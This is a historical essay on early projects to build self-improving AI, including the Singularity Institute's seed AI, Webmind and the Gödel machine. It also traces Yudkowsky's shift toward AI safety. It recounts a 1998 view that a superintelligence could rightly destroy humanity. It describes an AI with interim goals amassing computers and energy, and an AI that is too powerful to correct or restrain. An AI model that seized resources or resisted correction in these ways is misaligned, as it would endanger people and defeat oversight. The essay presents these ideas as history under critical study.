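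The new routine makes about 350 times fewer comparisons, and the AI can use the time saved to improve something else. But any competent programmer could have made this change, and like the work of the plan's self-optimizing compiler, it only makes the AI faster. To become more intelligent, the AI would have to improve something like the way it forms concepts. The old and new versions would then give different answers, and the AI would need good judgment to decide which were better. A mistake could also damage the judgment it would use to make the next change.

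### The 1999 objection and the 2002 estimate

Matt Gingell, a member of the Extropians' list, had seen this difficulty in September 1999 after skimming an earlier version of the design. He wrote that it looked like classical AI, with a central model of the world connecting modules full of knowledge about particular subjects. Yudkowsky replied that the modules contained small pieces of working code and dealt with subjects like causality and similarity, rather than storing facts about cars or the French Revolution. He also said the design had no central world model, because the AI's picture of the world was the combined contents of all the modules.

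These are real differences, but Gingell had also made a stronger objection. He argued that if you have written a program that can understand and improve itself in an open-ended way, you have already solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky answered, "Precisely," and said that writing such a program was the entire problem of seed AI. So the two men agreed that self-improvement could not provide the understanding a program needs to begin improving itself.

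Yudkowsky thought he differed from other AI researchers mainly in having "faced up to the problem". They chose systems that a small team could finish in a year, whereas he expected a transhuman AI to be enormous. Sixteen months later he told Fehlinger that he knew how to build one himself.

Simon McClenahan, another list member, described self-improvement and friendliness as separate applications that would run on top of a general AI. Yudkowsky replied in February 2002 that a seed AI had to include all three, and guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10% and friendliness 10%.

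These figures imply that a rival group that wanted only general intelligence would still have to do 80% of the work of building a seed AI. It could then add self-improvement with one-eighth as much additional work, and leave out friendliness. The estimate also makes the institute's small size harder to justify, because the institute still had to solve general intelligence, which much larger research groups had failed to do.

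### Advantages over people

The case for building a seed AI depended on what it could do that people cannot. Yudkowsky's papers describe several advantages:

- *Speed.* Computer hardware can perform a long sequence of steps millions of times faster than neurons.
- *Reliability.* A program does not get bored by repetitive work or lose track of a calculation when distracted.
- *Access to itself.* People are aware of only the highest levels of their own minds. You can remember a birthday party, but you can't watch your hippocampus store the memory. An AI could inspect and change its own code at every level.
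- *New senses.* Programmers could add a modality for code or any other subject, while people have to manage with senses that evolved for other purposes.
- *More hardware.* An AI could use additional computers as they became available, whereas a person can't add to his brain.
- *Coordinated redesign.* A designer can change several parts at once, even if none of the changes would help by itself.

Yudkowsky explained the last advantage with the example of an eye that has five essential parts. If a separate gene produces each part, and each gene is present in 20% of the population, only one individual in 3,125 will have a complete eye. A part that is useful only with the others will therefore not spread until the others are common. Each evolutionary step has to be useful immediately, but an engineer can design the complete eye and build all five parts.

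Some of the advantages are more convincing than others. Ordinary computers were already fast and reliable in 2000, but that had not made them intelligent. Access to source code is more helpful, but the AI's human programmers could also read and rewrite every line, so the AI would contribute only when it could understand some of the code better, faster or more cheaply than they could. Coordinated redesign requires even more understanding, because the AI would have to predict how several untested parts would work together.

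### Would self-improvement stop at the human level?

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to pass the human level without slowing down. His argument has four steps:

1. Once a mind has any general intelligence, it can use that intelligence to build more.
2. An AI can do this to itself much more easily than a person can, because it can read and rewrite its own code.
3. Human intelligence is simply as far as evolution happened to get, with slow neurons and a brain suited to hunting and gathering. It is not a natural limit.
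4. So an AI that reached the human level would still have room to improve and would be better at improving than people are. It would continue.

The third step is the strongest. Evolution often finds good designs but rarely the best ones, so the human brain is very unlikely to be the best possible mind. But even if better minds are possible, it doesn't follow that a human-level AI could design one. After fifty years of AI research, humans had not worked out how to build a mind equal to their own.

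The first step leaves out how much intelligence the job requires. A child has general intelligence but can't contribute to AI research. Similarly, the "imbecilic mind" might be able to tidy its code but be far from able to redesign itself. Eurisko's attempts to improve its control code had always produced bugs. An AI in this position would stop improving far below the human level unless its programmers did the rest of the work.

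The second step is true of small repairs, as in the example of the duplicates, but it is less clear that it is true of a complete redesign. Yudkowsky thought the parts of a mind depended heavily on each other, so changing one would often require changing many others. He also advised AI researchers to assume that the problem "is always harder and deeper than it looks", even after allowing for this rule. The advice would presumably also apply to a seed AI, since it would be working on the same problem.

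Even if all of the first three steps are right, the speed of improvement depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose an AI takes one year to double its intelligence, and a mind with twice the intelligence does research twice as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, the AI finishes it in nine months. If it takes three times as much work, the AI needs eighteen months. When the same ratio applies to every doubling, the results are very different:

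| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 7 months | 27 days |
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 times | 18 months | 27 months | 38 years |

In the first row, the AI could complete any number of doublings within four years, until it reached a physical limit. In the third row, it would never stop improving, but people would hardly notice the later progress. Yudkowsky had no measurement of this ratio. Hanson objected in 1998 that people make the easiest improvements first, which amounts to claiming that the ratio is high.

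None of the rows shows a particular change at the human level, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a plateau exactly there would need an explanation. Progress might stall there because researchers can study the brain until they match it, but have no example of anything better. This would matter less for his design, which copied some of the brain's organisation but almost none of its details. The argument is therefore fairly good evidence against a natural ceiling at the human level, but much weaker evidence that a seed AI would reach that level or improve quickly afterwards.

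Later researchers also found the theory incomplete. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) examined limits on computation that would restrict a self-improving program. Yudkowsky himself wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody had formally modelled smarter minds producing still smarter ones. He quoted Sandberg's 2010 conclusion that there was a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could happen.

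### What became of Flare

The institute still wanted Flare after it dropped the AI industry, because a seed AI would need to examine and change its own code.

In *PROJ: Flare*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians on 16 July 2001 that the project had not started and had no money, but a programmer in Atlanta was interested in leading it as a part-time volunteer. The institute announced the launch a week later, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. Myshkin wrote in *Fwd: flare announcement* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that he hoped Flare would speed up the institute's AI work. The Flare Project eventually listed a team of five, including Yudkowsky, who was responsible for specifications and architecture.

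The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) described a programming language that the team was still designing. It predicted that programmers would use Flare to solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other language, and that people who merely learned to read it would think about programming differently. The team hoped to write the first line of code in late August. The institute expected to begin the AI in Python because Flare would probably not be ready in time.

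Timelines reports that the institute officially cancelled Flare in 2003. The copied Wikipedia article, *Yudkowsky*, says the institute quietly shelved the project less than a year after the launch. Both may be right if work stopped in 2002 and the formal decision came later. The article says the institute dropped Flare because its analysts had decided that inventing a language to solve the problem of AI "just reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". This was a harsher verdict than that of the critics in 2001, who argued that Lisp could already do the job.

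### Press and recruitment

The institute got a little press attention in 2001. In April, *Wired News* ran Declan McCullagh's article *Making HAL Your Pal*, about Yudkowsky's ideas for keeping a superhuman AI friendly. He had just set out these ideas in a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*. In May, the futurist website KurzweilAI republished a short institute paper on the same subject. In July, it covered the Flare launch in *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* and quoted Yudkowsky's view that existing programming tools were inadequate for AI. The coverage was useful publicity among people who already liked futurism.

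By April 2003 Yudkowsky wanted to find "extremely bright programmers". He described them in *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer*. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post about his reputation, dates it to 2003 and quotes it at length. For tasks that needed no deep understanding of AI, Yudkowsky wanted experienced programmers who could produce reliable work over a long period and preferably knew some cognitive science. He expected only a few places for "nongeniuses" and strong competition for them. The team would probably use Java.

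He was tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be "negatively useful", but promised not to hold one against an applicant permanently. He also told readers that much of the page was there to scare people away, and that the people he would hire did not need to read it all. This might have discouraged applicants who were merely curious, but it was also likely to discourage experienced researchers who could have found mistakes in the design, when the institute had one full-time researcher and no working program.

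The blogger at first thought the text was a parody, and a machine learning researcher he spoke to thought a crank had written it. When the blogger asked about it in 2017, Yudkowsky compared it to an old scientific paper that he would now write differently but did not retract.

Between 2000 and 2003, the institute produced papers on the design, guidelines for making an AI friendly, and a partial specification of Flare. It did not build the codic modality, a mind with the five levels, or any of the three stages of the seed AI. It announced a second researcher, the British software engineer Michael Wilson, in June 2004, but never assembled the private team that was supposed to build the seed AI. In November 2005, the copied Wikipedia article still described C++ or Java as a tentative choice of language for when full-scale programming began.

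## Other projects to build general intelligence, 1997 to 2010

In March 2001, when the Singularity Institute was paying only Yudkowsky, a New York company called Webmind had about 45 people working on a thinking machine. Several other projects also aimed at general intelligence and expected it to lead to self-improvement. They differed greatly in size and design.

| Project | Design | Staff and money | Promise | Outcome by 2010 |
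|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | Hand-written mind in five levels | One researcher at first, paid by donors | Seed AI, probably by 2008 to 2010 | Papers, but no AI |
| Webmind | Many small programs sharing one network | Up to 130 staff, paid by private investors | Self-rewriting AI by about 2005 | Closed in 2001 |
| Novamente and OpenCog | New versions of Webmind's approach | Small company, then an open-source project | Human-level AI by 2012, if funded | Specialised applications |
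| Adaptive AI | Several kinds of neural network working together | Private company | "Probably the first" general intelligence engine | Commercial product; research halted |
| Gödel machine | Program that rewrites itself only after a proof | One theorist | Optimal self-improvement, with no date | No practical version |

### Webmind

Ben Goertzel had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science at universities before he started Webmind. He wanted to write a program that would read everything on the internet, understand much of it and publish its own conclusions, which he thought would turn the internet into a "global brain". He told Webmind's story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a week after the company closed.

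He theorised that a mind is a large population of small programs, or agents, that find patterns in each other and create new agents. His first attempt, in 1994, used up the computer's memory and did little else. He started again in 1997 with the Webmind AI Engine, which stored its knowledge in a semantic network. Agents travelled along the links between its nodes and added to the network whenever they recognised a pattern.

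Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, in *Digital Intuition*, an overview from the spring of 2001, explain how the design changed. By late summer 1998 they had found that a few general-purpose agents were not enough, so they wrote specialised modules for reasoning, language, numerical data, evolutionary learning, and feelings and motivations. All the modules worked on the same network:

1. Some agents found loose associations between nodes.
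2. The reasoning module used the associations to decide which conclusions to look for.
3. The evolutionary module varied and combined existing material to make new concepts.
4. The reasoning module evaluated the new concepts.

For example, the engine might associate drought with wheat in the financial news, form a concept of droughts in wheat-growing countries, and check whether the concept helped explain prices.

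Goertzel's team found that the engine failed to learn language from text alone. This was a version of the problem Yudkowsky saw in semantic networks, that their symbols have no connection to perception. The team gave the engine grammatical rules written by linguists, but decided it also needed experience. They designed "Baby Webmind" to interact with its teachers in a simple world of files, directories and financial data. It would understand moving house by analogy with moving a file from one directory to another. Baby Webmind was not yet working in April 2001.

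The team finished version 0.5 at the start of 2001, and all the modules ran together for the first time. But the engine was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it. It also had hundreds of parameters, such as how speculative its reasoning should be, and the team had to find settings that worked together. Even ten parameters with three settings each allow 59,049 combinations, so a slow program was almost impossible to tune. The system had more than 750,000 lines of code, and one engineer rewrote the most important parts in about 5,000. Goertzel took this as a sign that the end was near, although the team had already redesigned the engine in 1998 and rewritten its core in 1999 and 2000.

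The company survived for three years on money from a co-founder's family, readers of a *Wall Street Journal* column, venture capitalists and Andy Siciliano, a retired banker who became chief executive. It grew to 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. Its first product used news stories to predict financial markets. Goertzel believed the product worked but found it nearly impossible to convince customers, who had met too many frauds. The company then sold software that sorted documents into categories.

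Neither product needed the AI Engine. The team found that simpler programs could do each job and were easier to tune. This counts against *The Plan to Singularity*, which relied on companies adopting an early general AI to save money. Webmind had many programmers and real customers, but specialised software that borrowed a few parts of the general system served those customers better.

When technology shares collapsed, many of Webmind's potential customers stopped buying. A foreign media company pulled out of an investment after eight months of negotiation, and part of a replacement deal failed because of a scandal involving one of the investors. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. Several dozen people kept working on its engine without pay. One of their former colleagues went home to Bulgaria to build his own thinking machine, which he expected to take three months.

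### Novamente, OpenCog and the receding date

Goertzel had been giving dates for his AI since before Webmind Inc. existed. *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008), a critical blog post, quotes his promise to put a prototype on his website in mid-1997. In its bankruptcy announcement, Webmind Inc. said it had scheduled the completed engine for mid-2002. In the same month, *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) predicted a first version within 18 to 24 months of getting new funding. This version was expected to know what it was, hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience. A couple of years later, the paper predicted, it would be able to rewrite its own source code, which might "set the Singularity in motion big-time."

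By June 2001 Goertzel had a business plan for a new company, Cognitive Bioscience (2001), which had about a dozen former Webmind staff and planned to sell software for analysing the activity of genes and proteins. He and Cassio Pennachin, who had led Webmind's Brazilian office, also designed a new general AI called Novamente. Like Webmind, it combined several methods, including logical reasoning and simulated evolution. They concluded that putting existing programs into separate modules would not work, because the programs represented knowledge too differently. All the methods had to share one representation, so Goertzel and Pennachin had to reinvent most of them.

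*AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!* (2006), a blog post about Novamente's plans, reports that the company expected to reach human-level AI in six years with proper funding. It hoped to have an artificial infant in a simulated world by 2007 and the equivalent of a young child by 2009. In 2008 Goertzel started OpenCog, an open-source project that took over part of Novamente's code. This brought the work closer to the volunteer development Yudkowsky had wanted in 2000. Goertzel thought OpenCog's design could lead to human-level AI in three to ten years.

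| Forecast made | What Goertzel or his company expected | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| By early 1997 | A public Webmind prototype | Mid-1997 |
| March 2001 | A conversational AI, then one that improves its own code | 2002 to 2004, then 2003 to 2007 |
| April 2001 | A first version, then one that rewrites its own code | About 2003, then about 2005 |
| 2006 | Human-level AI from Novamente | 2012 |
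| 2006 | A positive Singularity | 2016 |

The last forecast, of ten years "if we really tried", comes from a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". Goertzel spoke at a conference in 2009, and the magazine The New Atlantis reported that he now gave himself seven years, which left the target date unchanged.

Goertzel attached a similar condition to most of his forecasts, usually that someone would provide enough money. Novamente never had much, so its failure to meet the schedule does not show that the schedule was wrong. Webmind is a better test because it had money for a while, and Goertzel admitted that even then the engine was taking longer than he had first projected.

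### Adaptive AI and the movement of staff

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who had built up a computer company in South Africa, founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. in December 2001. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Justin Corwin*, a profile of one of the company's programmers, gives the goal as developing and selling "an effective — and probably the first — general intelligence software engine."

*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything. Voss wanted a system that would start with little specialised knowledge, acquire it through experience, and improve its own mental abilities by directing its own learning. His program combined several kinds of neural-network learning without closely copying the brain. It relied more on learning than Yudkowsky's design, which was largely hand-written.

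The company moved from research to commercial engineering in 2005. It completed its first engine in 2008 and launched a business to sell it. Voss later said that serving customers had helped validate the approach but had distracted the company from general AI. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he recalled in Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*. He started another company in 2014 to resume the research.

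The same few people worked on several of these projects. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, worked for Webmind and then for Voss before starting a doctorate in Switzerland at IDSIA, the institute where Jürgen Schmidhuber invented the Gödel machine. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Pei Wang, Webmind's first paid employee, brought his own half-finished reasoning system and kept developing it after the company closed. Goertzel became director of research at the Singularity Institute while also running Novamente, although he disagreed with the institute about safety. Ideas spread quickly as people moved between projects, but the projects were therefore not independent, and their agreement is not strong evidence.

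### The Gödel machine

Yudkowsky and Goertzel mostly left it to the AI's judgment whether a change to its own mind was an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, required a mathematical proof. His machine works as follows:

1. Its designers write an initial program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world by any ordinary method, and the other searches for proofs.
2. They add axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what they know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility might be the total reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life, after the cost of computation.
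3. The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each can propose a piece of code that would rewrite the machine.
4. The searcher looks for a proof that running this code now has a higher expected utility than leaving the machine as it is.
5. When it finds one, the machine runs the code, which may change anything, including the proof searcher.

In symbols, the machine has to prove that *U*(switch now) > *U*(keep searching). The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. For example, if a proposed rewrite would raise the machine's expected total reward from 100 to 110, but searching for another hour would raise it to 120, the machine should wait. Schmidhuber therefore called every rewrite "globally optimal", but only relative to the axioms and the searcher the machine has at the time.

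The search makes the machine impractical. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. If the language has *K* instructions, a program of length *L* gets a share of 1/*K*ᴸ. A program that would finish in *f* steps on its own may therefore take about *f* × *K*ᴸ steps in the search.

For a language with 64 instructions and a proof-writing program only 20 instructions long, the factor *K*ᴸ is 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 40 billion years to complete the search, even if the program itself took a single step. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because the factor does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem, and the standard notation for the efficiency of algorithms ignores constant factors.

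Schmidhuber knew this and pointed out that the machine could speed up its own proof searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to prove that the change was worthwhile. He gave examples with short proofs, such as a machine that gets a reward every time it presses a lever and can easily prove that it should stop preparing and start pressing. Proving that a change to a program that understands language was useful would be much harder, and the program's designers would need accurate axioms about the people it talked to.

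There are also improvements the machine could never prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Schmidhuber thought this mattered little, since people "cannot do much either" when no proof exists. But people often improve things without proofs. Programmers, for example, test a new version, keep it if it seems better, and go back to the old one if it fails. In his 2006 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber acknowledged that practical implementations "do not yet exist".

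The hand-designed architectures had nearly the opposite weakness to the Gödel machine, which would accept only good ideas but had hardly any way to find them. Webmind, for example, had many ways of producing ideas but no guarantee that any of them were good. Schmidhuber did make one problem of self-improvement precise, which neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel had done.

### Hall and the "bootstrap fallacy"

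J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also worked on nanotechnology, asked whether any machine could improve itself without limit. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported that many AI researchers dismissed the idea as the "bootstrap fallacy". He gave three arguments for their view:

- *Animals.* Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Humans learn a great deal more, but they do not improve exponentially either.
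- *Experience.* Researchers had been trying to build self-improving programs for half a century. Even AM and Eurisko, which came closest, eventually ran out of steam.
- *Bias.* Every learner has to favour some explanations over others. A strong preference makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow to be useful.

Hall still concluded that unlimited improvement was possible. His main evidence was the scientific community. Individual scientists get old and set in their ways, but others try different assumptions, and science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. He argued that if people can build one AI with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

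He doubted that a single AI would do this soon after it reached the human level. He thought the average person might fall just short of the ability required, and that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers." Unlimited improvement would require many AIs as capable as research scientists, so it would begin later and go more slowly than Vinge and Bostrom feared.

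This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would pass the human level without slowing down, because it gives a reason for a delay at about that point. It is less persuasive about the length of the delay. Hall himself calculated that ten years of progress in hardware would make the same AI a thousand times faster. Software is also easy to copy, so once there was one artificial research scientist, creating a community of them might require only more computers.

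### How the field got its name

Goertzel and Voss were isolated within AI research, and both thought that other researchers had abandoned the field's original goal. Voss estimated, rhetorically, that 80% of AI researchers did not want to work on general intelligence, that academic journals and funders diverted 80% of the rest, and that 80% of those who remained started from incorrect ideas. This would leave eight researchers in every thousand, and Voss thought nearly all of them lacked the resources to succeed.

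In 2002 Goertzel and Pennachin were preparing a book, with the working title *Real AI*, of papers by people who still pursued general intelligence. Voss told an interviewer for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg then settled on the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. He has said that they coined it, but the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. The book's editors and contributors made the term popular.

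In *Artificial General Intelligence*, published at the end of 2006, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the name for systems that understand and control themselves to some degree, solve complex problems in many contexts, and learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. They contrasted this with "narrow AI", such as programs that play chess or diagnose diseases. They preferred "general" to "human-level" because a machine might be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

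The book included Yudkowsky's five-level design alongside chapters on Novamente, Voss's system, Wang's logic and the Gödel machine. The editors admitted that none of the approaches had been "terribly successful yet" and that work on AGI had a bad reputation, as if it were an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. The most optimistic serious estimates they had heard for building AGI were five to ten years, and the most pessimistic were centuries.

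Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute held a workshop near Washington in May 2006. The first full conference followed at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and it became an annual event where researchers could present work on whole minds.

The community's forecasts were more cautious than its founders'. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises the answers of 21 people at the 2009 conference. Their median dates for an AI that could pass the Turing test, by imitating a person in conversation, were 2020 (10% chance), 2040 (50%) and 2075 (90%). Most favoured designs that combined several methods, as Goertzel did.

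### What the builders blamed

Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing and the need to earn money too soon. He thought Webmind should have raised enough money at the start for five years of research, as chip design companies sometimes do. Voss blamed commercial work. Schmidhuber thought a practical Gödel machine would need carefully chosen axioms and a better initial proof searcher.

Lack of money was clearly a problem, but it is not a sufficient explanation. Goertzel pointed to Cyc, which Lenat had started in 1984 to write down in a formal language everything a ten-year-old knows. Cyc had kept its funding for 17 years, and Goertzel thought it still had little to show except a very large database. Respondents to the 2009 survey changed their predictions by only a few years when asked to imagine $100 billion in funding, although some of them were shown $1 billion because of a typing error.

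The builders also had no good way to measure their progress. Goertzel wrote that there was no IQ test for the Webmind engine, and that nobody could design one until many programs of the same type existed. He still described the engine as three-quarters finished. He could count the modules his team had written, but a mind with most of its parts might still do almost nothing. Version 0.5, for example, had all its modules but was too slow to teach.

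Learning was the hardest part, and the larger designs left much of it until late. Webmind's team wrote modules for reasoning and language before they worked out how the engine would develop, and they ran out of money before they could teach it. Hall saw the same pattern in AI as a whole. He wrote that after fifty years, researchers were close to producing a mind with everything except the ability "to learn and grow".

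## From hurrying the Singularity to trying to make it safe, 2000 to 2026

The Singularity Institute promised its donors a "Friendly" AI, but until 2000 its founder, Yudkowsky, had thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the right goals by itself. He abandoned this belief in stages between 2000 and about 2003. It was the movement's most important change of mind, because if intelligence does not bring good goals, building a superintelligence as fast as possible could cause the disaster the Singularitarians were trying to prevent. By 2025 the institute wanted governments to stop everyone from building a superintelligence.

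### Why an AI was supposed to find the right goals

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors." In February 1999 Yudkowsky told Bostrom, on the Extropians' list, part of his reason for trusting them to find the right goals. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, had already supplied most of the rest. Together the argument runs as follows:

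1. Start an AI without any goals. Either some goal is worth pursuing or nothing matters.
2. If nothing matters, all choices are equally good, so this possibility gives the AI no reason to choose one action over another. It can therefore act as if something matters.
3. It doesn't yet know what matters, so its first goal is to think about the question. Yudkowsky called goals of this kind "Interim" goals.
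4. Moral questions have true answers, and a superintelligence will discover them.
5. Any other goals that the programmers put in will fade as the AI redesigns itself, because they have no deeper justification.

The second step is a calculation of expected value. Let *p* be the probability that something matters. Suppose action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 4 if something matters, and both are worth zero if nothing does. Then A has an expected value of 10*p* and B has 4*p*, so A is better whether *p* is 90% or one in a million.

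For the fourth step, Yudkowsky argued in August 1999 that some goals were objective facts about the universe, and that any rational system would arrive at them just as it would arrive at the speed of light. In *Singularity Analysis* he gave an 85% chance that, above some level of intelligence, the logical goals were certain to win.

None of this meant that people would be safe. In the same essay, Yudkowsky allowed that the ultimate good might involve breaking humanity down for spare atoms, and he claimed not to have "the vaguest idea" what a superintelligence would want. He still thought the design would fail safely. In December Yudkowsky (1998) repeated that an AI that went wrong, or decided life was pointless, would most likely shut down.

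The second step wrongly assumes that human preferences matter only if an objective morality supports them. A person who wants to live still wants to live if there is no objective morality, so for that person the two actions are not equally good. The fourth step also has a gap, because knowing what people call right is different from wanting to do it. A chess program could in principle learn every fact about morality and continue to play chess. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers still defend a weaker version of the early view. They argue that a superintelligence's goals would be too complicated to write in advance, so it would have to reason about what to want, and that this reasoning might lead it to ethics.

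### The first doubt

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled thinking in 2000 that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His theory could easily dismiss this objection, because if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But those people, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was paying for the project, would then have a reason to oppose it. Yudkowsky therefore began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality, thinking at the time that he was fixing a small hole in the theory.

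Yudkowsky confirmed the change on 14 September 2000, when he told the Extropians' list that, unlike two years earlier, he believed programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if there was no "meaning of life".

Suppose action A would kill everyone, which people rate at −100, and action B would leave them alone, which they rate at zero. A is now worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), and B is still worth 4*p*, so the AI should choose A only if it is more than about 94% sure that an objective morality exists.

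In the 2008 account, Yudkowsky presents the fallback as his own idea, but Bostrom had suggested something very similar in their exchange of February 1999. Bostrom proposed giving the AI respect for human rights as a fundamental value and leaving it free to change this if it discovered an objective morality. Yudkowsky replied that he could accept that outcome, but worried that a conflict between built-in goals and the ones the AI had worked out could drive it insane. A month later he told the list that he had separated his goal system from the idea of objective morality. So parts of the theory were changing earlier than he remembered.

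### *Creating Friendly AI*

The institute formally released the result of this work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, whatever goes on inside it. He ruled out methods that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such methods would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

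He illustrated the aim with an imaginary planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct the cars there. Its programmers would not have to specify, or even know, the right action for every situation.

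It is harder to deal with programmers who describe the goal itself badly. The book-length design had several parts intended to help:

- *One top goal.* Friendliness is the only thing the AI values for its own sake. It protects itself, for example, only because it can't help anyone if it is destroyed.
- *Statements as evidence.* The AI treats what programmers tell it as information about Friendliness, which may be mistaken. If they say "minimise accidents" and it sees that banning all traffic would do so, it should suspect that they left something out.
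- *Causes of statements.* The AI asks why the programmers said what they did. It can ignore a typing error, and it can use a principle they hold to correct a hasty example.
- *Injunctions.* The AI avoids some actions, such as killing people for a good cause, even when its reasoning recommends them, because the reasoning may be wrong.

This was a big advance on leaving the AI to discover morality or giving it a short list of rules. Goertzel and Drexler both praised it. But an AI that misunderstands what the programmers are trying to describe may also misunderstand their corrections. The design works only if the AI has a roughly right idea of Friendliness, and wants to improve that idea, before it becomes too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky sometimes summarised Friendliness as ending "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and pointed out that this would make sense to people but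 not to a young AI.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky wrote that in 2001 he had regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan, in case his theory of morality turned out to be wrong. He still expected to build the AI soon and wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

Messages from the time support this. In September 2000 Yudkowsky claimed that he could write a complete set of instructions for a superintelligence immediately if he had to, although he would have to take dangerous shortcuts such as relying temporarily on trustworthy people. In January 2002 he called his FAQ on the meaning of life "a bit obsolete" after *Creating Friendly AI*, but still recommended it. A month later he guessed that friendliness would take only 10% of the effort of building a seed AI.

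### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky traced his hurry to reach the Singularity to his childhood in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technology against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He came to see scientists and engineers as the good side in a long struggle, and people who warned about "risks as well as benefits" as either frauds or enemies of progress.

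Yudkowsky's views began to change in about 1997 or 1998, when other enthusiasts claimed that it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons. Some imagined unbreakable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb, and realised during the argument that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. He concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason for his existing plan to build AI as fast as possible. This account fits a message from December 1999, in which he wanted AI to end human history "before it gets ugly" and admitted that nobody knew what would come afterwards.

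Yudkowsky's decisive insight came partly from a science fiction story he was trying to write, as he described in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008). While working on his five-level design in 2002, he had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection. The story added a third case, a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any mind or evolution behind it. He saw that all three steer the future into a small set of the possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

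An AI could fit this description and still produce a bad outcome. It has a model that predicts the results of its actions and a utility function that ranks those results. If the programmers change the utility function, the AI will use the same model to pursue different results just as effectively.

Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. Until it found out what mattered, the AI would have collected things that are useful for almost any goal, such as computers and energy, without having anything to use them for. The 1998 prediction that it would shut down is little reassurance, because by the argument's second step the AI should keep going unless it becomes completely certain that nothing matters.

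In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated this realisation to late 2002. He decided he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI. This was difficult partly because other AGI researchers respected people who had code, or who at least said they would write it when they got funding. He had also believed, without noticing, that the future could not really be lost, and he now saw that this was wrong: "Nature was allowed to kill me." He rejected the argument that careful projects must hurry to beat careless ones, because an unsafe AI is just as deadly even if every rival's AI would have been worse.

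The date is less certain than the change itself. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, LessWrong's guide to the posts, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the final break in 2003. In the posts, Yudkowsky admitted that he was unsure of the order of events, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he could not bear to reread his old writing. He was still advertising for seed AI programmers in April 2003. He may have been recruiting for a later stage, but the advertisement does not sound as if he had recently come to a complete stop.

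The 1998 essay shows that he knew a superintelligence might kill everyone, and that he thought it would probably be right if it did. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, however, he remembered having assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal for the AI. He thought Friendly AI involved three problems: keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, choosing something good for the AI to do, and finding a way to specify a goal at all without automatically killing everyone. His answer to the problem of choice was *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, which would work roughly like this:

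1. The AI studies people to learn what they want and how they make decisions.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.
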